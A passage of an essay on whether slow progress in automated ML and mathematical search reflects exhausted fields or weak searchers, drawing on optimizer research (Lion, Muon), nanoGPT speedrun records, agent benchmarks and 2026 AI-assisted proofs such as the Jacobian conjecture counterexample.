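Muon also helps less after the main phase of training. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) adapted already trained language models to particular business tasks. Muon reached a slightly lower error than AdamW on all four datasets, but the resulting models did their tasks about equally well.

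Developers of large models have nonetheless adopted Muon, though they did not adopt most of its predecessors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 both used Muon for their main training, and that Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, now includes Muon.

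### How much Muon's success says about the stock

One reply is that Muon's gain is also modest. Its saving of between a tenth and a half is far smaller than the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which was at least sixfold. So someone can accept everything above and still think that no large improvements are left. Muon is a useful improvement, but the search's failure to find it is no reason to suppose that the search also missed something ten times as valuable.

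The reply is fair, but the pessimistic reading of automated search also claims that a search finds little because there is little to find. That was not true here. Under equal tuning, Lion gave language models almost no improvement. A better optimizer, Muon, was already within reach, since seven people found it the next year, but the search space excluded it. Khona and colleagues list ten variants of Muon, and some of them, including the one with Hyperball, save more than the original. A search confined to elementwise rules would have missed those variants too.

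Another objection is that Muon was hardly new. Shampoo multiplies the gradient matrix G on the left by (GGᵀ)^(−1/4) and on the right by (GᵀG)^(−1/4), using running averages of the two products. Without the averages, each factor multiplies a strength s by s^(−1/2), so the result is s × s^(−1/2) × s^(−1/2) = 1, which is what orthogonalization produces. Other researchers had orthogonalized gradients as early as 2015, and two of Muon's designers had already recommended Newton–Schulz iteration for doing so. Jordan's group put the pieces in an order that worked, made the calculation fast, and tested it in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

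Muon is weak evidence that wholly unfamiliar kinds of ideas remain undiscovered, because its main ingredient had been in print for years. That same fact makes it stronger evidence about search spaces. Lion's designers knew of Shampoo and left out the operations it needs, so their search couldn't reach even a family of methods that people had already invented. Jordan's group could take an operation from numerical analysis and add it to an optimizer, while a mutation can only rearrange the operations it is given.

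Human designers also had a poor record. Most of the new optimizers they designed between 2020 and 2025 had little or no advantage over a properly tuned AdamW. Researchers who choose candidates by understanding them can still test against a weak baseline, and these errors made the gains look too large. The speedrun avoids some of this problem because its baseline is the current record, which competitors have good reason to tune.

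The evolutionary search that produced Lion did not find Hyperball, although its programs had all the operations Hyperball uses, which are norms, multiplication, division and subtraction. Hyperball works with AdamW as well as with Muon. In one public benchmark, AdamW took 5,625 steps, while a version of Adam with Hyperball reached a slightly lower error in 4,875. Lion's programs could not have matched Hyperball exactly, because they had to treat every array in the same way, and Hyperball leaves some weights alone, such as those that represent individual tokens. Hyperball also starts slightly behind ordinary weight decay and overtakes it only as the learning rate falls, so the search might have rejected it after a 20-minute proxy run even if a mutation had produced it.

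## Language-model agents on training code that people had already improved

The search that produced Lion could use only the functions its designers had listed. A language-model agent that edits training code can write any operation the programming language allows, including matrix multiplication, and it has learned from much of the published research on neural networks. If the older searches found little because they lacked this knowledge and were limited to a fixed set of functions, agents working on similar problems should find more.

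### Karpathy's autoresearch

In Karpathy's system, autoresearch, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one chip, and measures its error on text kept out of training. If the error falls, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it in the next experiment. Otherwise, it undoes the edit and tries something else.

The agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and kept about 20 changes, as Kahn reported in Fortune. Karpathy then applied these changes to a larger model. The training time it needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to the newsletter *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*. The gains carried over to the larger model, unlike those of many of the programs in Lion's search.

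Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand and had missed all of these changes, but they were small. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists adjustments to AdamW's constants, an extra multiplier inside attention, and a different random seed, which there is no reason to expect would help anywhere else. The paper quotes Karpathy's own assessment: "It's not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)". The blind search behind Primer needed about 25,000 candidates, far more than the 700 here. Its two main changes saved more compute than these 20 did, but it also started from a less refined baseline.

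A second round found improvements that the first had missed. In a comment on Hacker News, Karpathy says he told the agent to look for ideas in the nanoGPT speedrun, where Jordan's group had tested Muon. The training time fell again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Most of the agent's new edits were tuning, but some changed the network's architecture. Two of the helpful edits used ideas from the speedrun that were already public during the first round.

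### The nanoGPT speedrun as a record of who found what

Speedrun entrants train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed error as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each new record comes with its code and usually an explanation, so anyone can trace where the improvement came from.

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents' abilities, classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026 in *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* (2026). Over that period, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

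| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | 6.7-fold |
| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | 3.0-fold |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6-fold |

The three factors multiply to roughly the total. Most of the progress therefore came from applying known ideas, especially early on. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but about a third of the later records came from inventions. METR also used an AI model to help rate how obvious each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas made training about 21 times as fast, and deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

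By March 2026, four records credited an AI system alongside a person. One system replaced slow Python loops with faster library calls and saved about 1.2%. Another merged two operations on the chip and saved about 0.9%. A third, called Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the attention settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

METR judged none of the four to be deep, but it doesn't treat this as strong evidence that agents are shallow, because recent human records looked much the same. Nobody outside the teams knows how much compute the systems used, how often they failed or how closely people directed them.

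In June 2026, an AI system from the company Recursive cut the contest's record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, according to a post by Yiping Wang that Backlist collected. This 3% gain is larger than either of the two AI contributions above that have published figures.

The cost of each improvement gives some idea of how much improvement is left. For a later study, *Expenditure horizon*, METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the work behind every record. A 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. This cost stayed about the same while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. The contributors said that good ideas were getting rarer but they were getting better at finding them. One said that the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute.

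When few improvements are left to find, each further percent gained should cost more than the last. But the estimates are rough, and they leave out the work of researchers whose papers inspired some of the records. METR itself doubts that the cost per percent would stay level over a wider range.

### Agents and classical search with the same budget

None of these results separates how well the agents search from how many improvements were left to find. A fairer test gives agents and older methods the same code and the same computing time.

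In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) did this with Karpathy's task. Software extracted 14 settings from the training code, such as learning rates and the number of layers, and the researchers set a range for each. Every method had 24 hours of training time, in five-minute trials, and the team repeated each search three times.

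Besides random search, the tests included three classical methods that learn from earlier trials but have no built-in knowledge of what settings such as the learning rate do. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, samples settings from a probability distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those that score well. TPE and SMAC are Bayesian methods, which build a statistical model of the scores so far and use it to choose the next trial.

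| Method | What it could change | Final error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | nothing | 0.991 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | any of the code | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic | any of the code | 0.9770 |
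| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

The agent that could change only the 14 settings did worse than random search. It took tiny steps and settled early on a narrow range of values. An agent with a stronger model and freedom to edit the code reduced the error almost four times as much as random search did, but TPE did equally well using no knowledge of neural networks. The difference between that agent and TPE is much smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

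Much of the classical methods' lead over random search came from avoiding crashes. More than half of the random trials ran out of memory, compared with 11% of TPE's. The best result came from a hybrid in which the language model received CMA-ES's internal state on about 30% of trials and could replace CMA-ES's suggestion.

Several very different searchers got results within about half a percent of one another, which suggests there was little more to gain from these settings in five-minute runs. Similarly, in the search space whose networks Ying and colleagues had all trained, the best network was only slightly better than what random search found. The close results are not evidence that the rest of the code had no improvements left. The agents could change that code too and found nothing there that put them ahead, but Claude Opus 4.6 is now several versions old.

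Agents did better against random search on a task where the choice of components mattered more than the numerical settings. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026), two language models designed systems that detect collisions in dashcam video, choosing from 108,000 combinations of options. After 50 trials, the agents' best system scored 0.985, where 1 is perfect, and random search's best scored 0.965. The choice of architecture explained 94% of the differences in score between systems, and the most important decision was to use a component trained on video instead of still images. An agent can guess this from the fact that the task involves motion, but random search has to find it by chance and then find good settings to go with it.

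Li's comparison was uneven, though. The count of 50 trials begins after the last bug fix, when the agents had already completed more than 7,000 experiments they could learn from. The paper also reports a score of only 0.9245 for the agents' best configuration in another analysis, so the exact size of the lead is doubtful.

### OPTScientist: a search language that includes Muon

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTScientist*, built a small programming language for optimizers that includes orthogonalization as a ready-made operation. Muon takes only a few lines in this language, but the search that found Lion could not express it.

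Four language-model roles run the search. A Theorist proposes an idea, a Designer writes it as several programs, an Engineer compiles, repairs and tests them, and a Reviewer scores the results and records them for the next round. The candidate programs train progressively larger models, from about 50 million to 514 million weights. The team then chose the winner with a longer run on a model of 1.1 billion weights. This guards against the overfitting to small proxies that affected Lion's search.

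The winner, RS-MR, is a modified Muon that rescales each row of the matrix before orthogonalizing it. It also shrinks the update in blocks of the matrix where the running average of past gradients disagrees with the current gradient. RS-MR ended with an error of 0.7984, 0.57% lower than Muon's 0.8029. It was ahead at every checkpoint and needed almost no extra memory.

Ten optimizers from the search beat Muon in this test, and the best five were practically tied. This suggests that several optimizers similar to Muon are slightly better than it, as the human-designed variants also indicate. But the researchers picked the winner on the same test they used to report its advantage, which tends to exaggerate that advantage. The AdamW baseline also looks weak. It trails Muon by 0.095, about 20 times RS-MR's lead, whereas the carefully tuned Stanford comparison found only a small advantage for Muon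 in a model of similar size. All the optimizers used the same model, data and batch size, but the paper doesn't describe tuning each one separately.

The system can also extend its own language when it gets stuck, but so far only by adding shortcuts that the compiler expands into existing operations. Shortcuts make some programs easier to write, and so more likely to be found, but they can't add an operation that the language lacks, and people supplied the crucial operation. Li and colleagues don't report a random or purely evolutionary search in the same language with the same budget, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the agents' reasoning and how much from the better language.

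### TasteVal: changing only the researcher

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates the searcher's strength more cleanly. A "Researcher" decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and a "Coder" does the programming. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, while the Researcher can be any of 20 language models or a human expert. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100.

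The score is a ratio of compute. If the best expert needs all 40 hours to reach a result and a model reaches it in 20, the model scores 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $280 per attempt, and the experts cost about $9,100.

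Weaker models had scored far lower on the same tasks. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, scored 0.07, which means that the expert could match its final result with about 7% of its compute. Older models often improved little on their first solution and went on to adjust its settings. Only 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved after the 30th hour, compared with 43% for the newer Claude Fable 5.1. Since the tasks were the same, the older models plateaued early because of their own limits, not because few improvements remained.

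Opus 5.5's score of 2.3 measures how quickly it reached a result that a person had also reached, not how many improvements it found. Measured only by the quality of the final result, models' performance has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

The tasks, which cover text and images, include choosing training data, training and adapting language models, predicting human preferences, and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that no model can learn the answers. In every task, someone else has already chosen the problem. Success has a clear numerical score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute, and one chip is enough. TasteVal doesn't measure the ability to handle slow and expensive tests, run many experiments in parallel, or decide which problems deserve attention, all of which are part of research on the largest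 models.

In modified versions of four tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method, so models had to devise their own measure of progress. This roughly halved the scores of the two models tested, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The models judged results less carefully than the best experts, who measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed.

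A language model checked 540 final submissions by AI systems against the published literature and found no wholly new components. It found none in the experts' submissions either. Most of the experts' submissions combined known methods, and 8% changed one substantially. Forty hours on a narrow task may be too little time to invent anything, so this result can't show that people are more inventive than agents.

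### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty, both of METR, offer a simple explanation for why agents can beat experts and yet stop improving. They compare improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple, while a robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches.

Let λ be the share of apples within the robot's reach. Let x_A and x_H be the amounts spent on agents and on people, and r_A and r_H the rates at which each finds apples that are still on the tree. Then

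apples remaining = λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both agents and people can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick. Spending more on agents therefore doesn't shrink the second term.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents can reach only the low apples, which are 30% of the total, that r_A is 1 per $1,000 and that r_H is 0.1. With $1,000, an agent finds 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, of the low apples and none of the high ones, which is 19% of the total. The table also gives the share found with larger budgets.

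| Total budget | Agents alone | People alone | Agents for the first $1,350, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% | 19% |
| $3,000 | 29% | 26% | 34% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% | 67% |

Agents find improvements faster at first, but people overtake them in total improvements found at about $3,400 of spending. The best plan is to use agents until another dollar spent on people would find as much as another dollar spent on agents, which happens here at $1,350. Running a second identical agent afterwards achieves little, because it searches only where the first has already searched.

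In practice, an observer sees only the number of finds, not these percentages. There might be 30 finds and then almost none. If the agent could reach only 30 apples, its record would be the same whether the tree held 31 apples or 3,000, so the observer can't tell from the record how many are left on the higher branches.

Cunningham and Shetty present the model as a simplification. A "low" apple is whatever an agent finds easy, so the model can't predict which ideas those will be. They assume that finding one apple doesn't help with the next, and they leave out shortages of compute for experiments, people who work with AI assistance, and the possibility that human discoveries create new openings for agents. A second version, in which the robot grows by eating the apples, concerns self-improvement. They also estimate the agents' reach loosely, at about a week of professional work in one place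 and about a month in another.

### How the model fits later results

METR tested the idea in July 2026 by starting six agents from speedrun record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, with access to 32 chips. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their code. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did cut the training time, by about 1% and 1.5%. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of their ideas but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which it found by examining how long each training step took, impressed the maintainer most.

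These results mostly fit the model. METR calculated that people became the better investment after spending $2,300 on GPT-5.5 or $3,300 on Opus 4.8, and after much less for the weakest agents. These amounts depend heavily on the cost of human improvements. If a 1% speedup by people costs $1,000 instead of $2,500, the limit for Opus 4.8 drops to $120. Cunningham (2026) had argued in an earlier essay, *Expenditure on Agents*, that the returns to spending on agents generally fall quickly because agents usually either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all.

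The speedrun also gives some evidence about improvements that are harder to find. By June the public record had fallen about 7%, from record 78's 85.56 seconds to 79.7, and Recursive's system then cut another 3%. METR's agents showed no knowledge of these later records. So a saving of nearly 10% was still possible when GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found nothing, and even Opus 4.8 found only a small part of it.

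The apple-picking model's assumption of a fixed reach fits less well in the speedrun's optimizer track. Entrants there try to use as few training steps as possible, and they may change little except the optimizer and its settings. *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment* describes what happened when the company Prime Intellect ran agents on this track. Muon needed 3,500 steps, and the best public record at the start was 3,225. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950. After about 10,000 training runs, Prime Intellect concluded that the agents were very good at tuning and combining methods but struggled to come up with new ideas, and "need upstream human records to keep improving". Karpathy's second round followed the same pattern. Each human discovery gave the agents more to work with, an effect the apple-picking model leaves out.

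Stronger models then went further. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models, some lasting more than a week. They started from 3,290 steps. These are the best results for five of the models, from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
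| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |

Fable 5 saved more than twice as many steps as Opus 4.8 did. As the model predicts, the more capable agent found improvements that the less capable one had missed. But the returns did not fall off as sharply as in the invented example. Half of Fable 5's saving came after the first day, and METR likewise found that each doubling of the budget gave its better agents about the same gain, well into the thousands of dollars. When returns fall off this gradually, it is hard to tell whether an agent has reached its limit or stopped too soon.

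The comparison between models is imperfect because the runs differed in length and in the software around the model. Newer models may also have learned from public speedrun results in training. In tests that started from a much older record, METR saw Opus 4.7 apply later improvements that it had learned in training.

People were still ahead on this track, with a claimed record of 2,600 steps. According to Plushcap's summary of Prime Intellect's study, the leading models mostly found known optimizer techniques, not fundamentally new methods. Even Fable 5's large saving therefore mainly shows how much agents can still gain by recombining published ideas.

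## Open mathematical problems before and after stronger AI systems

Mathematicians keep public lists of unsolved problems, some of them decades old, so anyone can count how many a stronger searcher solves. AI systems became much better at mathematics during 2026, which directly tested whether a long record of slow progress means little is left to find.

### What AI had solved by early 2026

The 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős left 1,179 conjectures, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* They range from minor curiosities to central questions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a website that tracks them. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, Quanta Magazine (2026) reports, although people had solved some of them years earlier.

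AI systems then helped to solve several dozen Erdős problems, which the mathematician Terence Tao thought were the easiest ones. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports his estimate that AI could solve only one or two percent of open problems with minimal human help. He added that many of the Erdős problems had never been studied systematically. Cunningham and Shetty quote his tally from early 2026 of "fifty-odd" problems solved with AI assistance and "like six hundred to go". Tao compared the tools to machines that can jump two metres, let loose in a mountain range. They had reached the tops of the lowest walls, and he thought the next big advance in the models might get them over a few more.

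### The results of late 2026

By December, many open problems had been solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had recent solutions. Thirty-two were solved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record was four in a full year, so the new rate was about 16 times as high.

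Ranking by mentions makes this a stricter test than the Erdős list, because many mathematicians know these problems and have had reason to try them. But the ranking doesn't measure how hard people tried or how much each result matters. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) had suggested a similar but cruder measure in August, the rate at which people solve problems on older lists such as David Hilbert's.

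The wave included the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly prime numbers are spaced and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November with the company's internal Claude models, six weeks after OpenAI released a proof of a weaker version. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens says he had thought of even the weaker version as "complete science fiction".

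djbinder found no support for the idea that AI was mostly finding counterexamples, which are single cases that disprove a general claim. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The proportion matters because a program can sometimes find counterexamples by trying enormous numbers of cases, so a surge in them might reflect more trials and not much more insight.

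Counterexamples made up almost the same share of OpenAI's October release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, of which 78 (21%) were counterexamples. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By a very rough estimate, the average result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

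The model produced nothing publishable on about nine problems out of ten. OpenAI gave no figure for unsuccessful attempts when it announced solutions to ten problems in the summer, at under $2,000 each, as Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Success rates were much lower than one in ten in a controlled test on 68 significant Erdős problems that were still open in August, described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). With $300 to spend on each problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and four other AI systems solved none.

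These failures are a reason to expect less from a single attempt at one problem. But 32 solutions in the top 100 are far too many for a field that had little left to find.

### The Jacobian conjecture: easy to check, hard to find by chance

The Jacobian conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Such a map is reversible at close range if, near any given input, no two inputs produce the same output. The conjecture was that every polynomial map reversible at close range must also be reversible as a whole.

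Alpöge announced a counterexample on July 20, 2026, and credited Anthropic's Claude Fable with work leading to it. The map turns three numbers (x, y, z) into these three:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, lists three inputs that all produce (−1/4, 0, 0): (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). Anyone can check this by hand. For the second input, the last line gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The map's Jacobian determinant, an expression built from its derivatives, equals −2 everywhere, which confirms that the map is reversible near every point. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the result with proof-checking software and reported that other computer verifications appeared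 on the day of the announcement.

Finding the map is hard. For polynomials of this size, the determinant could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which must cancel, and each of the three polynomials has only 120 adjustable coefficients. Tao concludes that brute force would be highly unlikely to find such a map. A rough count supports this conclusion. The counterexample has 16 terms when multiplied out, with whole-number coefficients between −12 and 12. Even a searcher who knew this in advance would have more than 10^49 maps to choose from, a billion times the upper estimate for the number of organisms that preceded humans.

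Mathematicians later worked out an explanation, retold by Tao, that makes the map look much less miraculous. It starts with a rule that takes a pair of expressions, one linear and one quadratic, and multiplies them to get a cubic. If the cubic has three different factors A, B and C, it can arise as A times BC, B times AC, or C times AB, so three inputs share an output. A slight change to the cubic changes each of these pairs only slightly and never turns one into another, so the rule is reversible near each pair.

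This first version has too many dimensions, so one has to take a three-dimensional slice that behaves like ordinary space. Up to symmetry, there are only three kinds of slice to try, and one works. The right idea thus reduces more than 10^49 candidates to three. The explanation came after the map, so it doesn't show how Claude Fable found the map. Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric reason why that slice works.

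### Colouring the plane without a bigger graph

Another 2026 result replaced a stalled search. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four with a network of 1,581 points that needs five colours, and Jaan Parts later found one with 509.

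The obvious next step was to look for a larger network that needs six colours. OpenAI's proof that five colours are not enough instead shows that any five-colouring of the plane could be turned into a more regular type of colouring, and that no five-colouring of that type exists. Mathematicians had studied regular colourings for decades, but nobody had used them to reach a conclusion about all colourings. When OpenAI announced the result, Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, first assumed that its system had done a clever search for such a network.

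A theorem by Nicolaas de Bruijn and Erdős implies that a finite network needing six colours exists. The old search could therefore have found it in principle, but the network may be far too large for anyone to find that way. The failure to find one was evidence about the method, but very little evidence about whether the answer was five.

### A new algorithm for linear programming

Most of the 2026 results are theorems, but some are algorithms, which are closer to what automated AI researchers would look for. Linear programming finds the best mix of quantities under a set of constraints, such as how much of each product a factory should make with the materials it has. Good general methods have existed since 1979, but their guaranteed maximum number of steps depended on how many digits the input numbers had. A strongly polynomial algorithm would have a maximum that depends only on the number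 of quantities and constraints, and grows at a manageable rate. The mathematician Stephen Smale put finding one on his list of problems for the 21st century.

OpenAI released such an algorithm in November 2026 and disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture the same week. Huiberts calls these "the two big open problems in optimization" in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The conjecture concerns the many-sided shape formed by all the allowed mixes. The simplex method, a classic approach to linear programming, starts at one corner of this shape and moves along the edges to the best one. The conjecture was that a reasonably short route exists between any two corners. Francisco Santos had disproved a stricter version in 2010, but the longest route in his shape was only 5% over the proposed limit, and researchers disagreed about whether the weaker version was true.

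Together, the two results resemble the case of Lion and Muon. If some shapes have only very long routes between certain corners, no rule for choosing the next edge can guarantee a short walk between every pair. Someone could have spent decades improving such rules without getting the guarantee, and that failure would not have been evidence about algorithms that work differently, one of which did exist.

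### Where AI research differs

Before 2026, then, slow progress on famous problems mostly reflected the limits of the people and programs working on them. Many of the solutions used published ideas. The mathematician Roman Sauer writes in the collection by Proofs and Prompts that a construction he had used in unexpected contexts turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The proof of the weaker Riemann result describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Agents in the nanoGPT speedrun also gained mainly by recombining published ideas, so a system better at recombining them might find much more there too.

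The analogy is weakest for testing. A proof checker such as Lean checks a complete formal proof exactly and with little computation, and a correct result doesn't stop working at a larger scale. In the formula from the first section, d, the chance that a test recognises a good idea and that its gain survives, is therefore close to 1. Testing in mathematics isn't always this reliable. According to Leech and colleagues, only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. But a new training method has to be tested in noisy runs on small models and then in expensive runs on large ones. For this reason, Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find it harder to improve the main training phase of language models than, say, the prompts and software around a finished model. A system with good mathematical ideas could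 have equally good ideas about training and still find fewer improvements, because testing them all would be too expensive.

Unlike proofs, training runs give partial credit for small improvements. Tao complained in early 2026 that AI tools for mathematics either succeed or fail and are bad at identifying useful intermediate steps. A searcher with little insight can therefore get further on training code than on a hard theorem, which may be why blind evolution could improve the Transformer.

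A well-posed conjecture is also either true or false, so a strong enough searcher will usually find a proof or a disproof, although a few conjectures can't be settled from the usual axioms. Nobody knows whether a training method ten times as efficient as today's exists. The wave of solved conjectures is therefore better evidence about how much ability was missing than about how many useful methods remain undiscovered in another field. The linear programming result is more relevant here because it could have turned out that no such algorithm exists.

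A new algorithm may save almost no computation. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects the ideas behind them to become useful eventually. One of these results is a faster Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. For a list of a billion numbers, its formula improves on the standard one by less than one part in a trillion. Such a result can settle an important theoretical question, but it would give practically no speedup in training.

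A stronger searcher can also use up the supply of good open problems. Tao (2026) wrote in September that people were now mining them "in a non-renewable fashion". He compared this to a country that is surrounded by an ocean but runs short of drinking water, because anyone can invent endless new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most would teach mathematicians nothing.

Matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computation in training a neural network, shows how quickly a field can go from apparently stuck to truly exhausted. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n raised to some exponent. The method taught in school has an exponent of 3. By 1990 researchers had reduced it to about 2.376, and by August 2026 to 2.371. OpenAI then reached 2.25 in October, an improvement more than 20 times as large as that of the previous 36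 years. (These are theoretical exponents, and methods of this type are usually too cumbersome to run in practice.)

Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports one expert's expectation that either someone would soon beat the exponent of 2.25, or a month or so without progress would suggest that it was optimal. In November OpenAI proved that it is optimal, at least for arithmetic circuits, the standard model of such calculations. A month without progress from the new systems would have been good evidence that the limit was near, unlike the previous thirty-six years of tiny gains. Nobody has such a proof for training methods, so the record of searches is the only evidence of how much improvement is left.

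## How to tell an exhausted field from a weak searcher

The table compares the main cases so far. Its last column shows which of these four causes of a low yield best explains each result: an exhausted field, a weak searcher, a narrow search space, and a poor test or strong baseline.

| Searcher | Search space | Test | Baseline | Yield | Found later or elsewhere | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
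| Natural selection | Possible organisms | Survival and reproduction | Existing organisms | Human intelligence, after billions of years | Spacecraft and other designs with no living counterpart | Weak searcher with a vast number of trials |
| Random search | 423,000 networks in NAS-Bench-101 | Complete training runs | ResNet-like network | About half the achievable gain | Networks outside the space with less than half the error | Narrow space |
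| DARTS and similar methods | 10^18 convolutional networks | Short runs on small images | Average random network | At most 0.69 points on CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | Narrow space |
| AutoML-Zero's evolution | Programs built from school mathematics | Tiny image tasks | Two-layer network | Mostly known techniques | Convolution and batch normalization, which people already had | Weak searcher and narrow space |
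| DiscoRL's meta-gradient | Rules that one network design can express | Scores in games | Hand-designed rules | A rule that rivals the best | Tasks on which older rules still win | Yield not low |
| Primer's evolution | Programs built from simple functions | Short training runs | Transformer with later improvements | A sixth to a half of training compute | Hybrids of full and linear attention | Yield not low |
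| Lion's evolution | Mostly elementwise optimizers | 20-minute runs on tiny networks | AdamW | Almost nothing on language models | Muon and Hyperball | Narrow space |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Any speedrun code | Repeated timed runs | A record people had refined | Nothing that held up | Nearly 10% less training time | Weak searcher |
| Mathematicians and older programs | Any proof | Checking the proof | Existing theorems | At most four of the top 100 problems in a year | 32 in six months | Weak searcher |
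| Anyone trying to beat 2.25 in matrix multiplication | Arithmetic circuits | Checking the proof | The exponent 2.25 | Nothing | A proof that 2.25 is optimal | Exhausted field |

Exhaustion is the best explanation in only one row, but the table can't show how common exhausted fields are, because its cases are not a random sample. People notice a failed search when a later discovery shows what it missed, and that can't happen in an exhausted field. Someone who has just finished a disappointing search also doesn't have the information in the sixth column, so they need other ways to tell the causes apart.

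### Does the yield keep rising with more trials?

In the invented example from the first section, 23,000 trials found about nine ideas whether the stock held 10 or 900. Running the search for another 23,000 trials separates the two possibilities:

small stock: 10 × [1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^46,000] ≈ 10

large stock: 900 × [1 − (1 − 1/2,300,000)^46,000] ≈ 18

The extra trials find about one more idea if the stock is small and about nine more if it is large.

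A yield that keeps rising is good evidence that more ideas remain, but a yield that levels off is harder to interpret. Suppose the stock contains the 10 easy ideas and 900 very hard ones, each of which has a 1 in 2.3 billion chance of being found per trial. The second 23,000 trials would find about one more easy idea and, on average, 0.009 hard ones. This result would look just like the result from the small stock, even though hundreds of ideas were left.

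The searcher may also be stuck. In the search that produced Lion, scores levelled off after about 300,000 programs. Chen and colleagues then started a new round from the best program found so far, and the scores rose again.

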